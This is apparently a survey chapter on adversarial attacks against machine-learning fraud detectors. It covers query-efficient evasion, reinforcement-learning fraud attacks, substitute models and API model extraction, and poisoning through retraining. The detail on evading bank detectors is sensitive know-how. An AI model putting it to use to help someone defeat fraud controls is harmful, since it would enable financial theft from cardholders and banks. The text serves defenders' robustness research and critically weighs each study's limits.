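In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony made an early attempt to adapt these methods to fraud detection. They took Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a score-based method called ZOO from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library. Their main public test used the German Credit data, which contains 1,000 loan applications. They treated the 300 rejected applications as frauds and trained an XGBoost model to recognise them. They then used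 the attacks to try to get 82 correctly rejected applications accepted.

Without changes, all three attacks failed every time. The library assumed that a model calls something fraud when the score exceeds 0.5, but fraud models often use a much lower threshold because fraud is rare. The threshold here was 0.192. One rejected application scored 0.275, so the library would have counted it as a success before changing anything. For ZOO, the team also replaced the quantity that the attack minimises with one based on the real threshold:

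loss(x) = max(s(x) − τ, −ν)

The constant ν is normally zero. A larger value makes the attack aim further below the threshold, which helps if the attacker plans to use the result against a different model.

With the threshold corrected, all three attacks succeeded every time, but many of the altered applications contained impossible values, such as a yes-or-no field that was neither 0 nor 1. The team added a step that rounded or clipped each value to a valid one. They also locked four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history, which they assumed an applicant couldn't change.

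They then changed the distance measure. Standard measures treat all fields alike, but human investigators look at some more than others. The new measure gave a low weight to changes in fields that influence the model but investigators rarely check. The team assumed that investigators would check 10 of the 20 fields.

| | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the library's threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
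| Success with the real threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible values before correction | 47.6% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| Changes to checked fields, standard distance | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| Changes to checked fields, new distance | 214 | 465 | 133 |

The new measure reduced the number of checked fields that Boundary Attack changed per application from about seven to fewer than three. All three attacks still had a 100% success rate after the team locked the four fields.

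The rise from 0% to 100% mostly shows that the library had the wrong threshold, so it is weak evidence of how hard the model was to fool. The attacker could also change 16 of the 20 fields, far more control than a payer has over a payment model's inputs. Cartella and colleagues don't report how many queries the attacks used, so it's hard to judge whether anyone could run them against a detector that limits or monitors its traffic.

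In their most realistic test, the team submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a live fraud detector, which they don't identify. The detector gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The team had prepared the transactions on a substitute model, so the test shows that altered fraudulent transactions can pass a live system, but not what repeated queries to that system would achieve.

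### A decision-based attack designed for tables

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) designed a decision-based attack for tabular data in *Boundary on the Table*. The attack makes increasingly large changes to an input until the label flips, then bisects to find the boundary. It then moves the fields back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the label stays flipped.

The closest of their five datasets to payment fraud covers credit-card applications, and the model predicts whether each will be approved. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of cases against XGBoost, 95.9% against a random forest and 97.4% against logistic regression. An earlier black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha on the same kind of data had success rates ranging from 32% against a decision tree to 86% against a linear model. The two teams trained different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

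Kazoom and colleagues describe the attack as needing few queries, but they report iterations, each of which can involve several queries. The attack averaged between three and eight iterations on the easier datasets and ten on the card applications, where ten was the maximum allowed. By their analysis, the final stage alone can take up to K × d queries, where d is the number of features and K is the maximum number of updates to each. With 15 features and ten updates each, that would be 150 queries.

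The attack also ranks features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Calculating these values normally requires many numerical outputs from the model, but the attacker is supposed to see only labels. The paper doesn't explain how the attacker would get the values or count the queries needed. The high success rates therefore probably overstate what an attacker who sees only approvals and declines could achieve.

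### Why the number of queries is the wrong cost

Most research on query-based attacks tries to reduce the total number of queries. This makes sense if every query costs the same, as when an attacker pays a fixed fee for each call to an image service. It makes less sense for a system that looks for bad behaviour, because a rejected query can lead to a blocked account or card. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a cost with two parts:

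cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the detector classifies as bad. Every query costs c₀, and a flagged one costs an extra c_flagged, which may be much larger than c₀.

Every existing attack tested had at least half of its queries flagged, which is unsurprising because these attacks spend much of their time testing both sides of the classifier's decision boundary. On a standard image classifier, HopSkipJump typically needed 1,752 queries to find a small enough change, and 953 of them were flagged. Boundary Attack needed 4,555, of which 3,843 were flagged.

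An attacker who can risk only one flagged query can start with a query the detector accepts and change it in small steps until the detector rejects one. This remedy comes from an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because starting halfway up could break the egg and leave you with only a rough answer.

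In the two-feature example, bisection used four queries, three of which were rejected. Moving from the accepted end in steps of one-sixteenth of the line locates the boundary just as precisely with five queries, only one of which is rejected. The number of extra queries grows quickly as the attacker needs more precision. If the line has 10,000 possible positions, the options are roughly as follows.

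| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | About 14 | About 7 |
| Coarse steps, then fine steps | Up to about 200 | 2 |
| Fine steps only | Up to about 10,000 | 1 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built these searches into existing attacks and reduced the number of flagged queries by between 1.5 and 7.3 times. The resulting increase in total queries varied greatly. The next table compares some of the modified attacks with the originals on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. RayS and OPT are two more decision-based methods that repeatedly measure the distance to the boundary in different directions.

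| Modified attack | Flagged queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, fine steps | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times more |
| RayS, coarse then fine steps | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |
| OPT, fine steps | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times more |
| OPT, coarse then fine steps | 4.1 times fewer | 4.6 times more |
| HopSkipJump, fine steps | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times more |

They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack typically needed 225 queries to reach a given size of change to the image, and 172 of them were flagged. The modified version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, an attacker using the modified version would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

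Counting only flagged queries can also mislead. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) consider someone attacking an image filter on the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day per account. With one of the modified attacks, the attacker makes about a million harmless posts for every 100 flagged ones. The attacker might lose ten accounts because of the flagged posts, but the harmless ones would use up the daily limits of about 400 accounts.

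One search method accounts for the ratio between the costs of flagged and accepted queries. If a flagged query costs three times as much as an accepted one, the search tests a point a quarter of the way from the accepted end towards the flagged end, instead of halfway. The method also moves the points used to estimate the boundary's direction further into the accepted region. On image models, these changes improved results by up to 40% in some settings. When a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as an accepted one, ordinary bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as this search.

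None of these experiments involved payments, and the modified attacks rely on many unflagged queries, which would be hard to make at a checkout. Thousands of small purchases would stand out in a card's payment count, and each accepted purchase would change the card's aggregated features, so the decision boundary may move while the attacker is searching for it. The RayS and OPT variants that only modestly increase total queries are more relevant than those that need hundreds of times as many, but they also assume a fixed boundary.

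Eykholt and colleagues also object that the modified attacks still produce up to a few hundred flagged queries, which they consider plenty to alert a defender.

Flagged queries have different consequences for an attacker who can call the scoring API. A fraud API is meant to receive suspicious payments, so a high score need not lead to a penalty for the caller. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same situation with the commercial image detector, which charged the same price for every query. They doubt that security-critical systems return confidence scores, but fraud APIs do return them to the merchant. A score-based search starts from the rejected input, so all its early queries are flagged. Those flags would defeat an attacker who can only submit payments, but may hardly matter to one who calls the API unless somebody monitors the calls.

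### When every query is a fraud

Lunghi (2025), in a doctoral thesis on card fraud, tested some of the most common attacks from the research literature and found that they performed poorly because they were designed for attackers with a separate test phase, which card fraudsters don't have. HopSkipJump and similar methods also start a new local search for every input, so they need about as many queries for the hundredth fraud as for the first.

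FRAUD-RLA, an attack designed by Lunghi and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It tries to get as many frauds accepted as possible across all its attempts, including the early ones made while it is still learning. It therefore has to balance exploration with exploitation. Trying unfamiliar kinds of payment (exploration) may reveal a better pattern, but repeating one that has worked (exploitation) is more likely to get the next fraud accepted.

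The researchers treat each round of their threat model, in which the attacker sees x_k but not x_u and chooses x_c, as a one-step partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions made with incomplete information. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it rejects it. Over T attempts, the attacker wants to maximise

Σ (1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u))

where f is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance.

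FRAUD-RLA doesn't search for one best payment. It learns a probability distribution over the controllable features and draws each payment from it:

x_c ~ N(μ(x_k), Σ(x_k))

N is a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. Its centre μ sets the most likely payment, and its covariance matrix Σ sets how widely the attempts spread and which features vary together. A small neural network calculates both from the known features, so different cards can lead to different choices. Many similar methods learn only the centre and set the spread by hand. Lunghi and colleagues learned the covariance as well because payment features are related. For example, payments at luxury shops tend to be larger.

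The Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm uses the rewards to update the network. It makes choices that did better than expected more likely, and limits how much the distribution can change in one update. The attack starts with no payment data, and its settings were the same in every experiment. Tuning them for a particular detector might have made the attack stronger.

### The detectors and the mimicry baseline

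The experiments used three sources of data:

- A generator of artificial card payments from the Fraud Detection Handbook. Its features keep their meaning, so the researchers could separate the payment's own features from those summarising the customer's or the terminal's history.
- About 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013, published on the data-science site Kaggle. The publishers had transformed most of the features to protect privacy, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control or know.
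- Three artificial classification problems of increasing difficulty, with 16 or 64 features and no connection to payments.

The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset. They combined each model with a crude rule that rejected payments with extreme values, so the attack couldn't succeed just by pushing a feature to an absurd level.

The FRAUD-RLA paper compares its attack with mimicry, in which the attacker imitates genuine payments. Mimicry fits a statistical distribution to a sample of genuine payments and draws the controllable features from it, without learning from the detector's answers. The comparison favours mimicry in one respect, because FRAUD-RLA starts without any payment data. Mimicry worked about as well with a sample of 1,000 payments as with the entire training set, so even a small leak of genuine payments could give an attacker most of the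 benefit of the full set.

The next table gives results on the generated payments. Each success rate is an average over all attempts up to that point. The last column shows the best result from any version of mimicry.

| Detector | Unknown to the attacker | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Nothing; all features controllable | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
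| Random forest | Terminal features | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | Customer features | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | Customer and terminal features | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Neural network | Nothing; all features controllable | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Neural network | Terminal features | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Neural network | Customer features | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
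| Neural network | Customer and terminal features | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The tests in which the attacker knew neither the customer nor the terminal features are the closest to ordinary stolen-card fraud. In them, FRAUD-RLA's success rate, averaged over 4,000 attempts, was 0.97 against the neural network and 0.28 against the random forest. A bank comparing the two models on ordinary test data would have seen almost no difference, since each missed about a fifth of frauds (recall was 0.81 for the network and 0.82 for the forest).

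Lunghi and colleagues note that earlier research also found random forests more robust than neural networks, but they don't establish why. A plausible explanation is that the forest relied mainly on the customer and terminal histories, which the attacker couldn't change, just as a was fixed at 8 in the two-feature example. This would explain why mimicry and FRAUD-RLA did about equally badly, and why thousands of attempts brought so little improvement. The neural network may have let unusual combinations of the controllable features outweigh a suspicious history.

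Other datasets show a similar gap, but the forest can still fail badly. On the Kaggle payments, with half of the features unknown and another quarter known but fixed, FRAUD-RLA averaged 0.64 against the forest and 0.96 against the network. When it controlled every feature, the figures were 0.91 and 0.93. On the easiest artificial problem, where both models had perfect recall on ordinary data, the attack got past the forest about 3% of the time and the network about 96% of the time, with the features divided as in the first Kaggle test.

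Mimicry sometimes did better than FRAUD-RLA, mostly when the attacker controlled all or most of the features. On the intermediate artificial problem, with every feature controllable, mimicry evaded the random forest every time, while FRAUD-RLA had an average success rate of 0.53. FRAUD-RLA's trial-and-error learning helped most when the attacker could not control many of the payment's features, which is also the more realistic case.

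### What the learning period costs

An attack's average success rate can hide a high failure rate early on. Against the random forest, with the attacker controlling all features, FRAUD-RLA succeeded in 15% of its first 300 attempts, or about 45 payments. Under the paper's threat model, a rejection also blocks the card, so the attacker would lose around 255 cards to make those 45 payments. A fraudster who did not adapt might have done slightly better, since the forest missed about 18% of the ordinary frauds in its test data.

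Later attempts succeeded far more often. An average of 0.37 over 1,000 attempts means about 370 successes, so roughly 325 of the 700 attempts after the first 300 succeeded, or 46%. By the same calculation, about 88% of the last 3,000 succeeded. Over all 4,000 attempts, the attacker would have had about 1,000 cards blocked. Only a large operation could afford to lose that many cards, and it would have to continue through several hundred failures before seeing much return.

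With both customer and terminal features unknown, the costs look very different for the two models.

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first 300 attempts | 228 | 60 |
| Failures in all 4,000 attempts | 2,880 | 120 |
| Success rate over the last 3,000 attempts | 29% | 98% |

An attacker facing the forest would keep losing cards at nearly the same rate however long they continued. An attacker facing the network would do well almost from the start, so only a very strict limit on the number of attempts would make much difference.

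### How far the results apply to a bank

The researchers balanced the datasets so that half of the payments were fraudulent. This affects the detector, though they say it doesn't directly affect FRAUD-RLA, which is reasonable because the attack never sees the training data. On the generated payments, the random forest had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.95, which in a balanced dataset implies a false positive rate of about 4%. If only 1% of payments were fraudulent, roughly five out of six alarms would be for genuine payments. A bank that declines flagged payments outright would probably raise the threshold to avoid this, which would let more fraud through. The attack might therefore be easier against a realistic threshold than it was in the experiment.

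Other assumptions help the attacker. The model is not retrained during the 4,000 attempts, and the attacker has an unlimited supply of cards and gets an immediate, clear answer every time. If an investigator blocked a card only after the payment had gone through, the attacker would wrongly learn that the payment was a good choice.

FRAUD-RLA also makes the attacker's task easier by treating each attempt as a separate one-step problem. One fraud has no effect on the next, so thousands of similar payments never raise a terminal's payment count or fraud rate. In a real detector, repeated use of a successful pattern could make it suspicious. A bank using FRAUD-RLA as a test could replay the attempts in sequence and update the aggregated features after each one.

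FRAUD-RLA also receives a reward of 1 for any accepted payment, whether it is worth €2 or €2,000, and the paper doesn't report the value of the payments that passed. An attacker could reach a 97% success rate mostly through purchases too small to be worth making. Multiplying the reward by the amount, and subtracting the cost of a blocked card after each failure, would better measure the danger and might change which detector looks safer.

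The setting in which the attacker controls every feature ignores the limits that a card's history imposes, and is mainly useful as a worst case. Even in this setting, the forest blocked most of the early attempts.

Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA isn't an immediate threat to any real system. It doesn't handle categorical features such as the type of merchant, or account for limits on how often a card can be used. They intend it as a way for defenders to test detectors, and are now investigating whether a model can be trained to rely more on features that the attacker can't control or see. The random forest's results on the generated payments suggest this might help, but a bank would also need to check how much ordinary fraud the model misses when it relies less on the payment itself.

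## Evasion through a substitute model

An attacker who probes a bank's fraud detector by submitting payments loses cards and accounts. Using a substitute model avoids most of those losses. The attacker obtains some payment data, trains an imitation of the bank's detector on it, tests candidate payments on the imitation, and submits only those it accepts. The bank sees only the submitted payments, so it has no probing queries to notice.

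The method works only if the attack transfers, meaning that a payment chosen to pass the substitute also passes the real detector. The two models don't have to be identical. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the detector computes 0.08a + 0.04b and rejects anything above 0.60. Suppose the attacker's imitation has learned slightly different weights:

ŝ(a, b) = 0.07a + 0.05b

| Input | Substitute's score | Detector's score | Detector's answer |
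|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = 4 | 0.55 | 0.56 | Accept |
| a = 7, b = 2 | 0.59 | 0.64 | Reject |
| a = 7, b = 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Accept |

With the same threshold of 0.60, the substitute accepts all three inputs but is wrong about the second. A more cautious attacker would lower the substitute's threshold to 0.525. The detector's score is never more than 8/7 of the substitute's, so every input the substitute then accepts will pass the detector. The attacker would also reject some inputs that would have passed, such as the first. A real attacker couldn't calculate the safe threshold without knowing the detector's weights, but could still lower the threshold and make fewer attempts, each with a better chance of passing.

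### Testing payments instead of records

Attack algorithms that alter aggregated features directly can produce records that no payment could create. On Ana's card, for example, no single payment gives both a seven-day average of €50 and a 30-day average of €40, because the first requires a payment of €75 and the second requires one of €40. The detectors in the Milan study used around 30 features, many linked in this way.

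Carminati and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with a raw transfer. Their program calculates the transfer's aggregated features from the victim's history and gives the result to the substitute, which they call an oracle. Every record it tests therefore comes from a transfer that someone could make. A €75 payment on Ana's card, for instance, would always appear with averages of €50 and €45.83.

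The attacker in this study fully controls only the amount and time of each payment. The money has to go to an account the attacker can use, which is normally new to the victim. The attacker fixes the amount in advance, and the program then looks for a suitable time. It doesn't need to try every minute, because the detector's counts and totals change only when a past payment enters or leaves one of the time windows they cover.

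### The Milan experiments

The data came in two sets from one banking group. The older set had 548,833 transactions by 53,243 customers, from January 2012 to August 2013. The newer one had 470,801 transactions by 58,481 customers, from October 2014 to February 2015. Both contained only genuine transactions. The team added synthetic frauds, about 1% of the total, following patterns drawn up with banking experts. Some imitated a thief using stolen credentials on another device, and others imitated malware that hijacks a transfer on the victim's device.

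The team trained six detectors on the newer data up to January and attacked them in February. Four were standard models. The fifth combined unsupervised anomaly detection with a random forest that learns from analysts' feedback (active learning). The sixth was Banksealer, which the bank was already using, with the settings its analysts had chosen. Each detector flagged the 1% of transactions it ranked most suspicious, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

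In the black-box setting, the attacker trained a random forest on the older data, with different features from the detector's, and knew each victim's January transactions. The team excluded customers with fewer than five transactions. It tried three strategies, each with 1,600 intended frauds:

- 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims
- 10 transfers of €10,000 from each of 160 victims
- 5 transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims

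The substitute accepted between 50% and 70% of the intended transfers, and the attacker submitted only those. The evasion rate is the share of submitted transfers that the detector accepted. The three figures in each table cell follow the order of the strategies. The grey-box attacker also knew how the detector computed its features.

| Detector | Recall on ordinary synthetic frauds | Black-box evasion rate | Victims for whom the detector caught the attack (black-box) | Grey-box evasion rate |
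|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% | 65%, 52%, 65% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% | 88%, 85%, 93% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% | 84%, 73%, 93% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Active learning | 90% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% | 64%, 78%, 90% |
| Banksealer | 12% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% | Not tested |

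Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, although it fell as low as 45% in one setting. The top of that range is not very informative because logistic regression missed more than half of the ordinary frauds and Banksealer missed nearly nine in ten, so an attacker hardly needed a substitute to evade them. XGBoost's results are more worrying because it missed about 6% of the ordinary frauds but at least 80% of those the black-box attacker had tested first.

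The random forest resisted the attack best among the standard models, and its results show why the evasion rate can overstate the attack's success. Under the first strategy, the attacker submitted about 12 transfers per victim. The forest accepted 63% of them but flagged at least one for 93% of the victims. One flagged transfer could be enough for the bank to freeze the account and contact the customer. The researchers conclude that the risk of detection would make the attack very inconvenient for a real criminal.

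Fewer, larger transfers brought in more money and led to fewer detected attacks, at least against the random forest. Reported losses rose from about €650,000 under the first strategy to €8.1 million under the third. Much of the increase came from the attacker trying to steal six times as much (€24 million rather than €4 million), but the loss as a share of the target also roughly doubled, from 16% to 34%.

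### Why extra knowledge helped so little

Knowing the detector's features made no consistent difference to the evasion rate, and in one case against the random forest the rate was lower with that knowledge (52%) than without it (60%). Having the detector's training data without knowing its features didn't help much either.

Full knowledge did change the outcome. The white-box attacker used an exact copy of the detector as the substitute and submitted only transfers that the copy classed as legitimate, so the bank detected none of them. Against the random forest, only 32% of the transfers intended under the third strategy were safe to submit. The white-box attacker stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the black-box attacker.

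Partial knowledge probably had a small effect because the black-box attacker already had older data from the same bank and used a random forest, a strong model for this task, as the substitute. The synthetic frauds in both datasets also followed the same experts' patterns, so the substitute and the detector learned from similar examples of fraud. The experiment therefore shows only that someone with an old dataset from the target bank gains little by also learning the detector's features or obtaining its current data.

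The detectors also stayed fixed during the attack. The researchers mention that banks can retrain regularly and have more data, so the study may underestimate how well real systems resist attack. Retraining carries a different risk, because undetected frauds can enter the next training set as genuine payments. The group's 2023 poisoning study reused the method to corrupt training data in this way.

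### Mimicry of a customer's habits

A fraudster can also imitate the victim's normal payments without training a model. Lunghi and colleagues describe this mimicry as a simple adversarial attack that began in research on network intrusion. The version tested alongside FRAUD-RLA copied genuine payments in general, but someone inside a hijacked account can copy that customer's habits, which should fit the aggregated features better.

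For Ana, this would mean payments of about €40 at noon, which leave her averages almost unchanged. But normal payments are usually small, which limits what the fraudster can steal, and making more of them raises the payment count. The fraudster can use a substitute model to estimate how far a payment can depart from the customer's habits before the detector reacts.

A fraudster also can't fully mimic a victim's usual bank transfers, because the money must reach someone the victim doesn't normally pay. All three feature sets in the Milan study included a marker for a recipient account that the customer had never used. A fraudster working from another device may trigger similar markers for the internet connection.

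### Altering the records directly

Carminati and colleagues also tested how well an attack would work if an insider could feed altered records directly into the detector. They trained a neural network as the substitute and used its gradient, which shows how to make small input changes that alter the score fastest. The best method fooled the neural network 99.3% of the time, but the same records fooled a random forest trained on the same data and features only 16.1% of the time. The attack also needed very large changes to some features, so it performed poorly even though the altered records didn't have to correspond to real transfers.

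Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, report much better transfer on card payments. They used the Kaggle dataset of 284,807 European payments, 492 of them fraudulent, and trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same 80% of it. They then attacked the logistic regression with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount ε:

x* = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

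Here J measures the model's error, and the sign of its gradient shows whether to raise or lower each feature to increase that error. With ε = 2.2, the model's recall fell from 92% to 56%, and larger changes had no further effect. The random forest misclassified 34 of the 36 records (94%) that had fooled the logistic regression.

That percentage leaves out the frauds that the logistic regression still caught after the attack. It had caught about 90 frauds in the test data before the attack, so the 34 successes are nearly 40% of the frauds the researchers tried to disguise. The study also doesn't compare the attack with random changes of the same size, so the random forest's errors might show only that it performs poorly on heavily distorted records. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison in a similar test on network traffic.

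Nothing in the experiment suggests that the altered records could be real payments. In the published example, the attack lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and moved the time by 2.2 seconds. A payer could easily make both changes. But the attack also moved all 28 anonymised features by 2.2, including one that had been almost zero. Those features are principal components, so each mixes several of the original ones, and Fok and colleagues didn't check whether any payment could produce the new combination of values.

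*Foe for Fraud* tests no defences but suggests adversarial training and other methods for future work. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its gradient attacks on loan records don't fully reflect what a borrower could change or what a lender would verify.

### Why models share mistakes

Two models trained on similar payments learn many of the same patterns. If most large payments to new recipients in the data are fraudulent, both models will probably treat such payments as risky. They also share blind spots, because the data contains few examples of some kinds of payment. Fok and colleagues give shared training data as one reason why attacks transferred between models in their study, but they didn't test this by varying the data.

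*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same tasks. Its attack kept the altered records within known rules, such as limits on each field and relationships between fields. On a task that used loan records, XGBoost had a recall of 67.9% before the attack.

| Substitute used against XGBoost | XGBoost's recall after the attack |
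|---|---|
| VIME, a neural network | 10.2% |
| XGBoost itself | 10.3% |
| Random forest | 42.1% |
| STG, a neural network that selects features | 58.5% |

A neural network was as good a substitute for XGBoost as XGBoost itself, while another tree-based model was much worse. Evidently, attacks do not always transfer better between models of the same type. STG was probably a poor substitute because it was hard to fool. Attacking it directly lowered its recall only from 66.0% to 52.6%, so there were few successful changes to transfer.

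The ranking of substitutes also changed with the task. On a dataset of phishing addresses, XGBoost was by far the best substitute when the target model was also XGBoost. A bank that tests its detector against attacks built on a single substitute could therefore overestimate how well the detector resists evasion.

### Copying a model through its API

An attacker without a labelled dataset can get the labels from the target model. In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the model's prediction API, records the predictions, and trains a copy on the input-prediction pairs. Building the copy takes many queries, but the attacker can then test fraudulent payments on it in private.

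Scores make the copying much easier than decisions do. With logistic regression, anyone can turn a returned probability p back into the weighted sum of the inputs x behind it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

For a model with d features, the attacker must find d weights (w) and one constant (β). Each returned probability gives one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are normally enough to solve for the whole model, or three queries if it has two features. Three accept-or-reject answers would show only which side of the boundary each input lies on.

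Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial cloud services. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and copying two decision trees on BigML's took 1,150 and 4,013. Every copy matched its original on all the inputs tested. When the researchers used only the predicted class, without confidence scores, some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries to copy, which is the main argument for hiding the scores.

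Recent work covers a wider range of models but usually produces less exact copies. In *CUTPURSE* (2026), Magara, Zhang and colleagues copied five types of model on six public datasets, none of them about fraud, with at most 1,000 queries each. The copies agreed with the originals on 80.1% of test inputs on average. The attacker received probabilities, had a few realistic examples to start from, and knew which type of model to train. Knowing the model type may not matter much, because *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) found that knowing the target's architecture gave no significant advantage, including on credit-default data.

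Some fraud APIs return reasons along with the score. In Magara and colleagues' tests, a ranking of the most influential features did not consistently help an attacker copy the model. Explanations that also included ranges of feature values improved some copies by up to 41 percentage points, but the attacker could calculate almost equally useful ranges from a small sample of data. The tests covered two standard explanation methods, so a vendor's own reason codes might reveal more or less.

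An attacker may not need realistic examples to copy a model. In *TabKD*, Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) generated artificial inputs that covered many combinations of feature values and trained copies on the probabilities the original models returned. On average, the copies agreed with the originals on 87.3% of predictions for XGBoost and 88.6% for random forests.

Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when fraud is rare. A copy that approved everything would agree with the first section's example detector on 94% of payments but be useless for planning fraud. TabKD shows a similar problem on credit-default data. Its copy of a random forest agreed with the original on 87.7% of cases, but the area under the copy's ROC curve was 0.49, no better than guessing. Its copy of an XGBoost model had 88.0% agreement and an area of 0.59. An attacker needs a copy that is accurate about suspicious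 payments near the threshold, and overall agreement is a poor measure of that.

Extraction can nevertheless lead to successful evasion. Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network on the probabilities returned by XGBoost and two other models, then used it to alter network-traffic records. In most settings, the altered records fooled the original models more often than random noise did. The attacker could change every feature freely, so some of the altered records may describe traffic that could not occur.

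These experiments leave out the stored history behind a fraud API's aggregated features, which the caller may not be able to see. Two identical requests can get different scores because the customer or merchant has had other payments in between. An attacker would have to reconstruct that history or build a copy of the model that works without it, and either would probably make the copy less accurate.

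### Where the attacker would get the data

The strongest reason to doubt that criminals will use substitute models is that bank datasets are hard to get. Carminati and colleagues call access to one the hardest of their assumptions to satisfy. Lacking real fraud labels may be less of an obstacle, because they trained their substitutes on genuine transactions with synthetic frauds added. But an attacker's invented frauds might resemble the bank's real cases less closely than the study's two sets of frauds resembled each other.

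Old data leaked from the target bank is the best-tested source for training a substitute model. The Milan substitute's data ended more than a year before the detector's began, and the attack still worked. Data from another bank might also work, but the study did not test this and lists it as future research. Customers, products and fraud patterns differ between banks, so the attack could transfer considerably less well.

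The closest evidence comes from Djilani and colleagues, who tested attacks on tabular foundation models. These models are pretrained and use a set of labelled examples when they make a prediction. The attacker had a different sample from the same population as the target's examples. On medical data, this sample worked about as well as the target's exact examples, and on loan data it worked better. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need the target's exact records, but it doesn't show that records from another institution would work.

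An attacker could do without a stolen dataset if many clients share a model, because a dishonest client could collect scores from the same model that protects the intended victim. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists services with many clients and leaked logs of inputs and outputs among the situations that expose a model to extraction. None of the experiments described here tested this attack on a vendor's fraud model. Its success would depend on how much of each score comes from the shared model rather than the individual merchant's history.

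The attacker also needs the victim's own transaction history. Carminati and colleagues suggest that an attacker might group similar customers and build one model for each group, which could reduce the effort of attacking each victim. They didn't test this either. All their attackers had at least a month of the victim's transactions, so the results provide little evidence about fraud on a stolen card whose history the attacker doesn't know.

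## Poisoning through fraud that goes undetected

When a detector accepts a fraudulent payment, the bank loses the money and also records the payment as genuine. The next version of the model learns from that record, so someone who keeps getting frauds accepted may be training the detector to accept larger ones.

In *AdvBench*, a 2022–23 master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Biarese states that a successful evasion attack is also a poisoning attack if the bank periodically retrains its detector. Zeng and colleagues list this form of poisoning among the threats to fraud detection and anti-money-laundering systems. Little research has examined it. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* names fraud detection among the systems that learn continuously from new data, but leaves gradual poisoning over many training cycles to future research.

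### The retraining loop

Most research on poisoning assumes an attacker who can write records into the training set. Ventura, in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a 2021–22 thesis from the same university, gives the usual formulation:

maximise L(D, θₚ) over Dₚ, where θₚ minimises L(D ∪ Dₚ, θ)

D is the bank's data, Dₚ is the set of poisoned records, θ is the model's parameters and L measures its error. The attacker looks for the records that do the most damage to a model trained on both sets. A payer can't solve this problem, because they don't have D and can't choose what the bank records about a payment.

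The retraining loop requires much less of the attacker. Let fₜ be the current version of the detector, with 0 meaning accept and 1 meaning reject. If nobody corrects its decisions, the data for the next version are

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ {(x, fₜ(x))}

for every new payment x. A fraud that passes enters the data with the label 0, for genuine. The attacker needs no access to the training set and no control over labels, because the bank adds the record and mislabels it.

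A simple invented example shows how undetected fraud can move the decision boundary. The detector looks only at the payment amount and places its boundary halfway between the average genuine payment and the average fraud. The bank starts with 100 genuine payments averaging €200 and 10 frauds averaging €1,800, so the boundary is €1,000. An attacker then gets ten frauds accepted before each retraining.

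| Training round | Frauds newly stored as genuine | Average "genuine" payment | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | €200 | €1,000 |
| First retraining | 10 of €900 | €264 | €1,032 |
| Second retraining | 10 of €1,000 | €325 | €1,063 |
| Third retraining | 10 of €1,050 | €381 | €1,090 |

The detector would have rejected a payment of €1,050 at the start, but accepts it after the second retraining.

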